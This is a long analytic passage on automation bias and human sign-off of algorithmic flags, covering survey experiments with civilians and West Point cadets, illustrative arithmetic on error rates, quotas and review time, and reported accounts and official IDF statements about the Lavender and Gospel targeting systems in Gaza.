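Earlier studies summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggest that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on machines, and that people over-rely less when they expect to have to justify themselves to others.

A common worry is that officials will follow an algorithm because they expect more blame if they depart from it and are wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way, using two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples. The experiments concerned judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice, and the results did not support the expected pattern of blame.

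This is reassuring about public opinion, but a reviewer's career depends more on superiors. Reviewers have a reason to read the file if they must defend each decision, and to hurry if they must explain a backlog. Robodebt's managers reported completed reviews to the minister as a success, so accountability in that scheme rewarded speed.

### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a military setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were representative, except that the Russian and Chinese ones covered only urban adults.

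Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Obstructions hid part of the aircraft. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, somewhat less than the shortest reviews soldiers have reported from Gaza.

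After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

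Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of switching to the AI's answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The results fit their theory, but background in AI accounted for very little of the variation between individual decisions.

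More skilled participants switched less often in response to AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Participants also switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the time limit.

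The switching rate has a serious weakness as a measure of automation bias, because it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one the same as the reverse. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice (53 per cent, against 50 for guessing). Taking the advice of a well-tested system is reasonable for somebody who is practically guessing, so much of the switching may have been justified trust, given what the participants had been led to believe about their adviser.

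### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn used civilians partly because they saw no reason to expect people who do such identification for a living to behave differently. Their follow-up with Laura Resnick Samotin of the United States Military Academy at West Point suggests that they do.

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task. They were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course, about 45 per cent of those invited. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

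This time the researchers looked directly at errors of commission, using only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the question. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent) and the young civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). When the AI was wrong, the estimated probability of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

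These figures probably understate the effect, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change their answer. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as accurate, roughly one in nine cadets and one in three civilians who started with the right answer gave it up.

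Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the count apparently includes people who already had the right answer and simply kept it, as most cadets presumably did. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that participants rejected nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so it is poor evidence that future officers are too sceptical of AI.

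The evidence for a difference in automation bias is stronger, although it rests on 20 mistakes by cadets. The cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were Americans surveyed in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived.

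Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the label did not predict accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The cadets relied on a label they could not check. That is sensible if their army tests its systems honestly and under realistic conditions, but risky if the label is wrong, since the better-trained reviewers would then be the ones most influenced by it.

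Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They call for similar studies of non-commissioned officers and of mid- and late-career officers. Cadets are likely future commanders, but they have not yet spent years vetting targets, and there is still little experimental evidence on the analysts who do.

### Why the results differ

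These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Dutch experiments tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, and found that they do not. The aircraft experiment with cadets measured how often people abandon a right answer for a machine's wrong one, and some cadets did. The difference between AI and human advice was also small in the aircraft experiments, and among cadets it was not statistically significant.

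Reviewers' ability to judge the case for themselves seems to explain more. Civilians who could barely identify an aircraft were more easily led than cadets who could, and hotline staff resisted wrong scores when they could compare them with a caller's account. Expertise was not always enough, since the AI's wrong answers still misled the dermatologists. The hiring and lending experiment differs because the flaw in the advice was a pattern that no single application would reveal.

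Choosing sign-off reviewers who are wary of machines will therefore not achieve much if the file contains only the machine's output. Without other evidence, a sceptical reviewer can reject flags at random and a trusting one can accept them at random, but neither will improve the decisions.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, whereas a reviewer may approve flags for months. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, describes how repetition affected operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator pressed a key to continue. Some operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always without harm, so the key press stopped working as a check. Software faults led to six overdoses,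 three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

Repetition can also weaken a machine's influence. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2018 study found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their earlier habits. An experiment with ten rounds cannot show whether the reviewers in a particular office will come to follow a machine more or less over time.

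The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half of the time, which would be unusual for a system that had passed any serious test. A more accurate system may be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has less reason to open the next file. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

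Participants also had no weekly quota of cases and no superior who expected them to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes among its oversight principles that, where an organisation measures throughput, overruling a system should not harm anyone's career. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's leadership and not from the operator's own bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The officers who handled Deanna Amato's debt under Robodebt were in that situation. They could have shown no automation bias on a test and still have raised the debt, because their instructions required it.

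The stakes of war are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course total for completing the survey. Horowitz and Kahn refer to research in which people trust algorithms less as the stakes of a decision rise, which is a reason to expect more care in war. But an analyst may lean towards approving targets for fear of wrongly clearing a fighter and feeling responsible for the deaths of fellow soldiers, and no ethical experiment can put a participant in that position.

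In the practice rounds, participants found out immediately whether they had identified the aircraft correctly. A targeting analyst may never learn whether a dead man belonged to an armed group, so even a conscientious one can repeat the same mistake for months without any sign of it.

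## The arithmetic of error rates, review time and quotas

An analyst who never learns which approvals were mistakes cannot work out an error rate from experience, but simple arithmetic can show what to expect, given a few assumptions. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration and describe no real army or system.

### Why a small error rate produces many false flags

Suppose software scans 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are members of an armed group. It scores each person and flags everyone above a chosen threshold, which includes 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 1,800 correct flags and 980 false ones, a precision of about 65 per cent.

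An officer could truthfully tell a minister that the system wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred, even though more than a third of the people on the list would be civilians. The share is that high because there are 49 civilians for every member.

The general formula, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives it, is:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate (the share of the population who are members), s is the share of members the system flags, and q is the share of non-members it wrongly flags.

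Screening of air passengers in the European Union has the same problem. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) write in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would produce about 500,000 false flags a year, because terrorists and serious criminals are so rare among passengers. The European Commission's impact assessment found that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six people, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. EU law requires a person to check every match. Wernick and colleagues object that the EU's highest court presumed these checks would work without considering how many false matches the low base rate creates.

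### What a quota does to the threshold

Suppose headquarters wants more targets, so staff loosen the threshold until the system catches 95 per cent of members and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. It now produces 1,900 correct flags and 2,940 false ones, so precision falls to about 39 per cent.

The additional flags are less accurate than that average suggests. Loosening the threshold added 2,060 names, of which only 100, or fewer than one in twenty, belong to members. If staff can meet a demand for a longer list by changing a setting, this can happen without anyone deciding to accept such odds.

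Only 2,000 real members exist, so a quota of 2,500 approved people would put at least 500 civilians on the list, however good the reviewers were. If half of the members die, surrender or flee during the war, the original threshold produces at most 900 correct flags alongside the same 980 false ones. Precision then drops to 48 per cent, and probably lower, because the remaining members are likely to be the hardest for the software to recognise.

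### The time budget of review

Soldiers have reported review times of 20 seconds per flag in Gaza. At that rate, one person could review the original 2,780 flags in about 15 hours. At 30 minutes each, the same flags would take 1,390 hours, or a week's work for 35 people. The looser threshold raises the total to 2,420 hours.

Ten analysts who each work eight hours a day for seven days have 560 hours in total. Divided by the number of flags, that allows 12 minutes per flag at the first threshold and 7 at the second, so the analysts have less time for each flag when the flags are less reliable.

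Naito (2026) writes this constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time a proper review of one item takes, and C the reviewers' total time. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip items or check each one less thoroughly, and undetected errors rise with volume. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis, and an army cannot use it to work out how many minutes a proper review takes.

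A quota of approvals tightens the budget further, because a refused flag does not count towards it. The time per flag is then:

time per flag = total reviewing time × share of flags approved / quota

Suppose the same ten analysts must approve 100 targets a day. If they approve every flag, they have 48 minutes for each. If they correctly refuse the 35 per cent that are false at the first threshold, they must review about 154 flags and have 31 minutes for each. At the looser threshold, refusing every false flag leaves them about 19 minutes for each. Whoever sets the quota and the number of analysts therefore largely determines the review time in advance, and the analysts who refuse the most flags have the least time for each.

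Some published targeting goals would be hard to meet with long reviews. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour. If reviewing each target took one analyst half an hour, 500 analysts would have to be working at all times. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, American forces reportedly hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war with Iran. Reviewing those at the same rate would take 1,500 analyst-hours, though staff can do much of that work before a war.

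Review teams also need enough capacity for busy periods, not just for the average load. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested policies for sending suspicious transactions to human reviewers. On one data set, the policy sent an average of 46 per cent of transactions to reviewers, below an illustrative limit of 50 per cent, but exceeded that limit in 40.8 per cent of the observations. Reviewers who can cope in an average week may have to rush through files in a busy one, and in war the busy weeks are the ones with the most strikes.

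Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, provide good evidence on what happens when real officials lose review time. Examiners at the United States Patent Office work to a quota, which the office monitors every two weeks, and promotion to a higher grade cuts the hours they may spend on each application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As their time per application fell by roughly half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

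The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since their inventors succeeded less often at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. Other effects of promotion are unlikely to be the explanation, because the researchers could compare these promotions with pay rises that left examination time unchanged.

Patent examiners who were short of time granted more patents because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to refuse it must grant it. Lack of time should likewise push targeting analysts towards whichever decision is their default.

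Hiring more analysts may only delay overload if the number of flags keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling reviewers' capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years if the reviewing load grows by 30 per cent a year. His argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit. An army can raise the threshold for flagging or switch the software off, so a backlog is partly its own choice.

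### Why a measured error rate does not travel

Suppose the army tests its software on 100 known members and 100 known civilians. It flags 90 of the members and one civilian, so 99 per cent of its flags are correct. With the same threshold and error rates, only 65 per cent of its flags are correct in the population of 100,000. The test is accurate, but its result is higher because half of the people in it were members, compared with one in fifty in the population.

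The test is also small, so one false flag among 100 civilians is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, which would mean 4,900 false flags in the full population.

Precision also changes when an army uses the software in a place with a different share of members. In a district where only 500 of 100,000 people are members, the first threshold gives 450 correct flags and 995 false ones, a precision of 31 per cent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes a similar calculation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its precision for violent reoffending was 47 per cent in a population where 17.3 per cent reoffended, and the paper projects 18 per cent where the rate is 5 per cent and 8 per cent where it is 2 per cent.

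An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The same paper reports that COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of white defendants and 14.2 per cent of Black defendants as likely to commit violence. Suppose that in the invented population the software wrongly flags 5.5 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of the civilians, and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, but the minority receives 539 of the 980 false flags.

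These examples hold the system's error rates fixed, but war changes them as well. If a system treats frequent changes of phone or address as signs of membership, families who flee will start to look like fighters. If that raises the false-flag rate from 1 to 3 per cent, precision falls to 38 per cent even if the threshold stays the same.

An experimental American target-recognition program failed when its input changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then images of several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right about 25 per cent of the time on the new images, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. A program's confidence score therefore cannot replace testing under the conditions of use.

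An error rate also depends on what the testers count as correct. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used software to extract facts from police reports of road crashes in Texas and calculated how many flagged cases people would have to review to reach 90 per cent precision. For six of the 16 facts, they needed to review none, and for one, 72.2 per cent. But these figures measured agreement with the official record, and the paper found that matching the record was very different from being right. The 10 per cent error rate that soldiers reported for an Israeli system likewise depends on which people the checkers examined, at which threshold, and how they decided who was a militant.

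### Learning from approved flags

Suppose reviewers with 20 seconds per flag approve 95 per cent of correct and incorrect flags alike. Of the original 2,780 flags, they approve 1,710 members and 931 civilians. If engineers then retrain the software on the approved names as confirmed members, more than a third of the new examples are civilians. The approval rate makes the software look 95 per cent precise, but its real precision is 65 per cent.

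In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts with suggestions from a language model. They tended strongly to adopt the suggestions and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its scores rose sharply, by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 for some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller where facts can settle the answer, but deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group often requires judgement too.

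Retraining on reviewers' decisions can also pass on their prejudices, much as the Dutch risk model could have reproduced officials' earlier choices about whom to check. Suppose the software flags the same number of people in the north and south of a city and is right equally often in both. If reviewers who distrust northerners approve all the northern flags and half the southern ones, the next version will tend to score northerners higher, which gives the reviewers more northerners to approve.

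In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) proved for a mathematical model of police patrols that a feedback loop can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but could not remove it, whereas correcting the data before it entered the system did remove it.

The software also gets no feedback about the people it never selects. A bank, for example, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. The paper's remedy keeps the rejected cases in the calculation and assumes the worst within a plausible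 range of outcomes. For targeting, one safeguard would be to have analysts who have not seen the scores investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged people. Little is public about how armed forces retrain these systems, so this feedback loop is a possible risk, not an established fault.

### What a good reviewer can add

Wolf's "detection rate" is the share of false flags that a human operator catches. The table applies it to the two thresholds, assuming that reviewers never remove a real member by mistake.

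| False flags removed by reviewers | First threshold: false flags left | First threshold: precision | Looser threshold: false flags left | Looser threshold: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 65% | 2,940 | 39% |
| Half | 490 | 79% | 1,470 | 56% |
| Nine-tenths | 98 | 95% | 294 | 87% |

Good review makes a large difference, but after the threshold is loosened, reviewers must remove two-thirds of the false flags to get back to the 980 that the first threshold produced without review.

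An operator can recheck the data the software used and ask whether the result seems plausible, or can apply a feature the software has not used. Wolf's example of the second method is the reported Lavender check that a flagged person was male. If half of the 980 false flags were women, that check would remove 490 of them within seconds. If the software had already learned that nearly all members are men, perhaps 49 of the false flags would be women, and the same check would leave 931. The operator is equally diligent in both cases, but in the second the software has already used most of the information the check relies on.

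People can sometimes see things that software misses. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers a mix of genuine matches and pairs of photographs of different people that commercial face-recognition programs had scored as similar. The volunteers did not know what the programs had decided. They wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest security range and 21 per cent of those from the strictest, and they accepted only 67 per cent of the genuine matches.

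At the strictest range's rates, the reviewers in the invented example would cut the false flags from 980 to about 206 and raise precision to 85 per cent, but they would also reject about 600 of the 1,800 real members. A commander with a quota to meet would notice the loss of those members sooner than the removal of about 774 civilians from the list.

The false matches that remained at stricter settings were harder for people to spot because those pairs looked most alike. Strict settings can still be worthwhile, because in the experiment they allowed about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest settings, while the share that volunteers missed rose only about two and a half times. However, reviewers who perform well at one setting may perform worse at another.

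Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between four programs of similar accuracy, perhaps because some programs rely more on the facial features that people use. An armed force could therefore choose software partly by how well its analysts catch the software's mistakes. However, the face experiment is a favourable case for human review, because people have a natural ability to compare faces but not to judge patterns of phone contacts.

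### Where the model is too simple

The calculation assumes that software scans a whole population and that one person then checks each flag. Armies often start from a narrower group. If intelligence staff first select 10,000 people with known links to the armed group, and 1,000 of them are members, the first threshold's error rates give 900 correct flags and 90 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent. But relatives, neighbours and colleagues of members share many of their traits. If the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the non-members instead of 1 per cent, precision falls to 67 per cent.

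Staff can also spend months checking targets prepared before a war, so many strikes in one day do not prove that reviewers rushed. For those targets, the relevant review time is the time staff had when they built the files, plus whatever they needed to confirm that nothing had changed.

How many more errors a second review catches depends on whether the second reviewer has new information. If two reviewers each catch half of the 980 false flags independently, 245 remain. If both read the same file and look for the same things, they may catch the same half, leaving 490. Auditors cannot tell which of these happened from an organisation chart that shows two signatures.

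A flag can also replace a stage of review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated software that flags mistakes in American food benefits, while staff also reviewed some cases in the ordinary way. Flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so if staff failed to correct an error after a flag, no later review would catch it. Armies that add software to the start of their process could avoid this by putting flagged names through the ordinary vetting too.

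Finally, false flags are independent in this model, whereas real errors often share a cause. One wrongly labelled chat group could put 200 of its members on the list at once, and reviewers who accept the label will approve all of them. Precision could then average 65 per cent even if nearly every flag were right one month and most were wrong the next. Reviewers who sampled a few files from the first month would have no warning of the errors in the second.

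## Soldiers' accounts and official statements on target generation in Gaza

An intelligence officer who used Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza as possible militants, said most of its mistakes happened when a suspect gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man and the system followed the phone. He spoke anonymously to the left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Most of what outsiders know about how Israeli soldiers approve targets proposed by software comes from him and a few colleagues, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of it.

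### From surveillance data to a proposed target

Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, flags buildings and other physical objects. The army says it combines data from many separate collections and suggests objects for analysts to examine because they are more likely to be linked to an armed group. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine for its November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* that Gospel's recommendations included private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived.

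The army set up a centre in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the centre produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation in Gaza, whereas the army had at times found only 50 in a year. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 122 a day in the 2014 war. Software does not explain the whole increase. In the first five days, half of the targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings, which sources said it bombs mainly to shock the population.

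Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, became public through the investigation *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024; reprinted by the AI Incident Database, 2024). Developers gave the system data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics they shared, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and people above it became potential targets.

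The best-known examples of these characteristics come from a 2021 book that does not name Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant and often changing phones or addresses. Abraham's sources identified the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book recommends building such a machine because people are a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets.

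The army used several tracking programs to locate the people on Lavender's list. One program, called Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Sources said the army attacked people at home partly because its surveillance systems could easily link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house.

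### What the officers said about sign-off

Before the war, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. According to testimony in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank, which expanded its list from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

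About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. From then on, sources said, officers had to treat its selections much like orders. They did not have to find out why the system had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence.

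The one remaining check was that the target was a man. The army assumed the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list meant the system had made a mistake. An officer Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and that recognising a male voice did not take long. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, the strike could go ahead, subject to an examination of the expected civilian deaths. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

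B. also said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and broader definitions added many police officers and civil defence workers. Another source added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level.

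Gospel's users described similar pressure. A member of the targets centre said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells a Yedioth Ahronoth report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, two days into the war, why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If the report is accurate, the need for approval still limited strikes in the war's first days.

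This is a processing quota only in the looser sense of an expected output, not a fixed number of approvals per officer. The officers who described it felt it personally.

Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Another thought officers should spend time verifying a senior commander but not a junior militant, because no army at war has time to build a case against every target.

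The officers' own numbers weaken the argument that time was short. Checking 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes an officer 20 minutes. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, which 200 people working eight-hour days could complete in 12 days. The targets centre had hundreds of staff. They had other work, and half an hour is far less than the old procedure required, but a shortage of analysts does not explain why the check shrank to 20 seconds. B. said that officers stopped making fuller checks once they came to rely on the system.

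### What the 10 per cent and the 37,000 can support

The reported 90 per cent measures precision, the share of flags that were correct, because staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already flagged. It therefore needs no adjustment for the rarity of militants in the population. For a random sample of 400, the sampling error would be only about three points either way.

The figure has other weaknesses. Staff reportedly checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also governs Gaza and employs police and civil servants, so an affiliated person was not necessarily a fighter. One source who worked with the data scientists said they had included civil defence workers in the training data, which would make the system more likely to select people with civilian patterns of communication. The checkers presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the system. The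 figure also applies only to the threshold used when they took the sample.

Some later accounts multiply the 37,000 names by the 10 percent error rate and conclude that the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number was probably higher if the list reached 37,000 at a lower threshold than the one the staff had tested. +972 gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership as about 30,000, so even if Lavender had found every member, about 7,000 names would remain. Some of these would be members of Islamic Jihad, though nobody has published how many.

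### What the sources could see

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked directly with AI target generation. B., a senior officer drafted straight after 7 October, served in a target operation room, as did another of the six. These officers could see the instructions they received, the system's output and the demands of their superiors. They were less well placed to know how other rooms worked or who was in a house when it was bombed. The Gospel investigation drew on interviews with seven current and former members of the intelligence community, some of whom knew the system of targeting mainly from earlier wars.

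Some of these claims are better supported than others. Four of Abraham's sources gave the figure of 37,000, and several described the male-only check, but the 20 seconds and the lowered thresholds come from B. alone. B. was estimating his own habit, but TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a strongly partisan Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, presents the 20 seconds as the average time the army allotted to each target.

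The sources also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, E., said that it happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others said that the army gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists after two weeks and later added tens of thousands of names. If E. is right, much of the bombing came before the approval, and Lavender mattered less than the investigation suggests.

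The Guardian's reports rely on the same witnesses, because +972 shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. The accounts are more credible because several sources admitted taking part in strikes that killed whole families, which people rarely invent about themselves, and because those who defended the system described much the same procedure as those who condemned it.

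In October 2026 Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarised Yaniv Kubovich's Haaretz interviews with former intelligence personnel. One said that reservists who had never served in intelligence sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for unimportant targets, and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. In this account, untrained people produced the flags themselves, on weaker evidence than a score that combines many signs. The testimony corroborates earlier accounts of the hunt for junior targets and the looser limits on civilian deaths, but not of the 20-second check. The Haaretz witnesses appear under initials, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had already spoken to +972.

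### The military's reply

The existence of both tools is undisputed. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender within days of the investigation. The army disputes accounts of what Lavender is and how analysts use it.

The IDF (2024) published its fullest account that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The army describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of people it may attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for targeting him. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing legal and humanitarian considerations. An analyst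 must also independently examine each suggestion from Gospel and the sources behind it. The army says the tools reduce errors by bringing relevant and recent intelligence to the analyst's attention.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, so this evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. It shows that the army had a system like Lavender in 2021, but it does not show how officers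 used Lavender after October 2023.

The army's description of Gospel has changed too. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that AI was selecting many of its targets in real time. The army now says that neither tool selects or generates targets on its own. The two statements can both be true if "producing" a target means suggesting it to an analyst who always decides. But the army presented speed as an achievement in 2023 and emphasised the analyst's role after it was criticised.

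The IDF calls it completely false that its systems autonomously select targets, but much of this denial addresses a claim the officers did not make. They said that people approved the targets and hardly looked at them. Read literally, the rule that the database cannot be the sole basis for a target would allow approval after only a check of the person's voice. In other statements, the army said that analysts must verify each target independently, which leaves less room for this, but these statements mostly describe what the directives require. Neither reply gives the time that analysts spent per target, the share of suggestions they rejected, the threshold, or the results of the accuracy check.

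*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection, but that the available evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. After the first reports on Gospel, its analyst had argued that such a tool had a limited role in targeting, but regarded the later reporting on Lavender as a challenge to that view.

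### How lawyers judge the practice

The duty to verify targets and the rule that doubt counts in a person's favour apply whether a name first comes from an analyst or a program. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the soldiers' accounts with the army's, reports Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan's view that the tools are only a preliminary step. On that view, using the software is no more unlawful than using an informant's tip, provided that a proper examination follows. *Expedient or Reckless?* expresses doubt that a 20-second examination could be a proper one.

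Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. The IDF states that staff must weigh the expected civilian deaths for each strike, not by category. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant, without examining each case. If they are right, the practice broke the army's own rules and can be condemned without any theory about AI.

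If the officers' account is accurate, the attacks they described could have waited for another look at each file. The targets were junior militants at home at night, and the sources said most of them were not engaged in fighting there. An attack on a rocket crew, by contrast, may have to happen within minutes. A defender could still argue that the officers did what was feasible, because the law allows commanders to consider delay and scarce staff, and the army had checked a sample before relying on the system. If analysts working by hand would also have been wrong about one man in ten, a longer review might have protected nobody. But staff took the sample to approve a method, and it gave no information about whether a particular man had lent his phone to his brother.

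Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. Their interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org is titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The strongest support for this charge in the testimony is that the army knew about Lavender's errors and knew its remaining check would not find them. If so, the army accepted in advance that some people would be wrongly targeted, and did not try to identify them.

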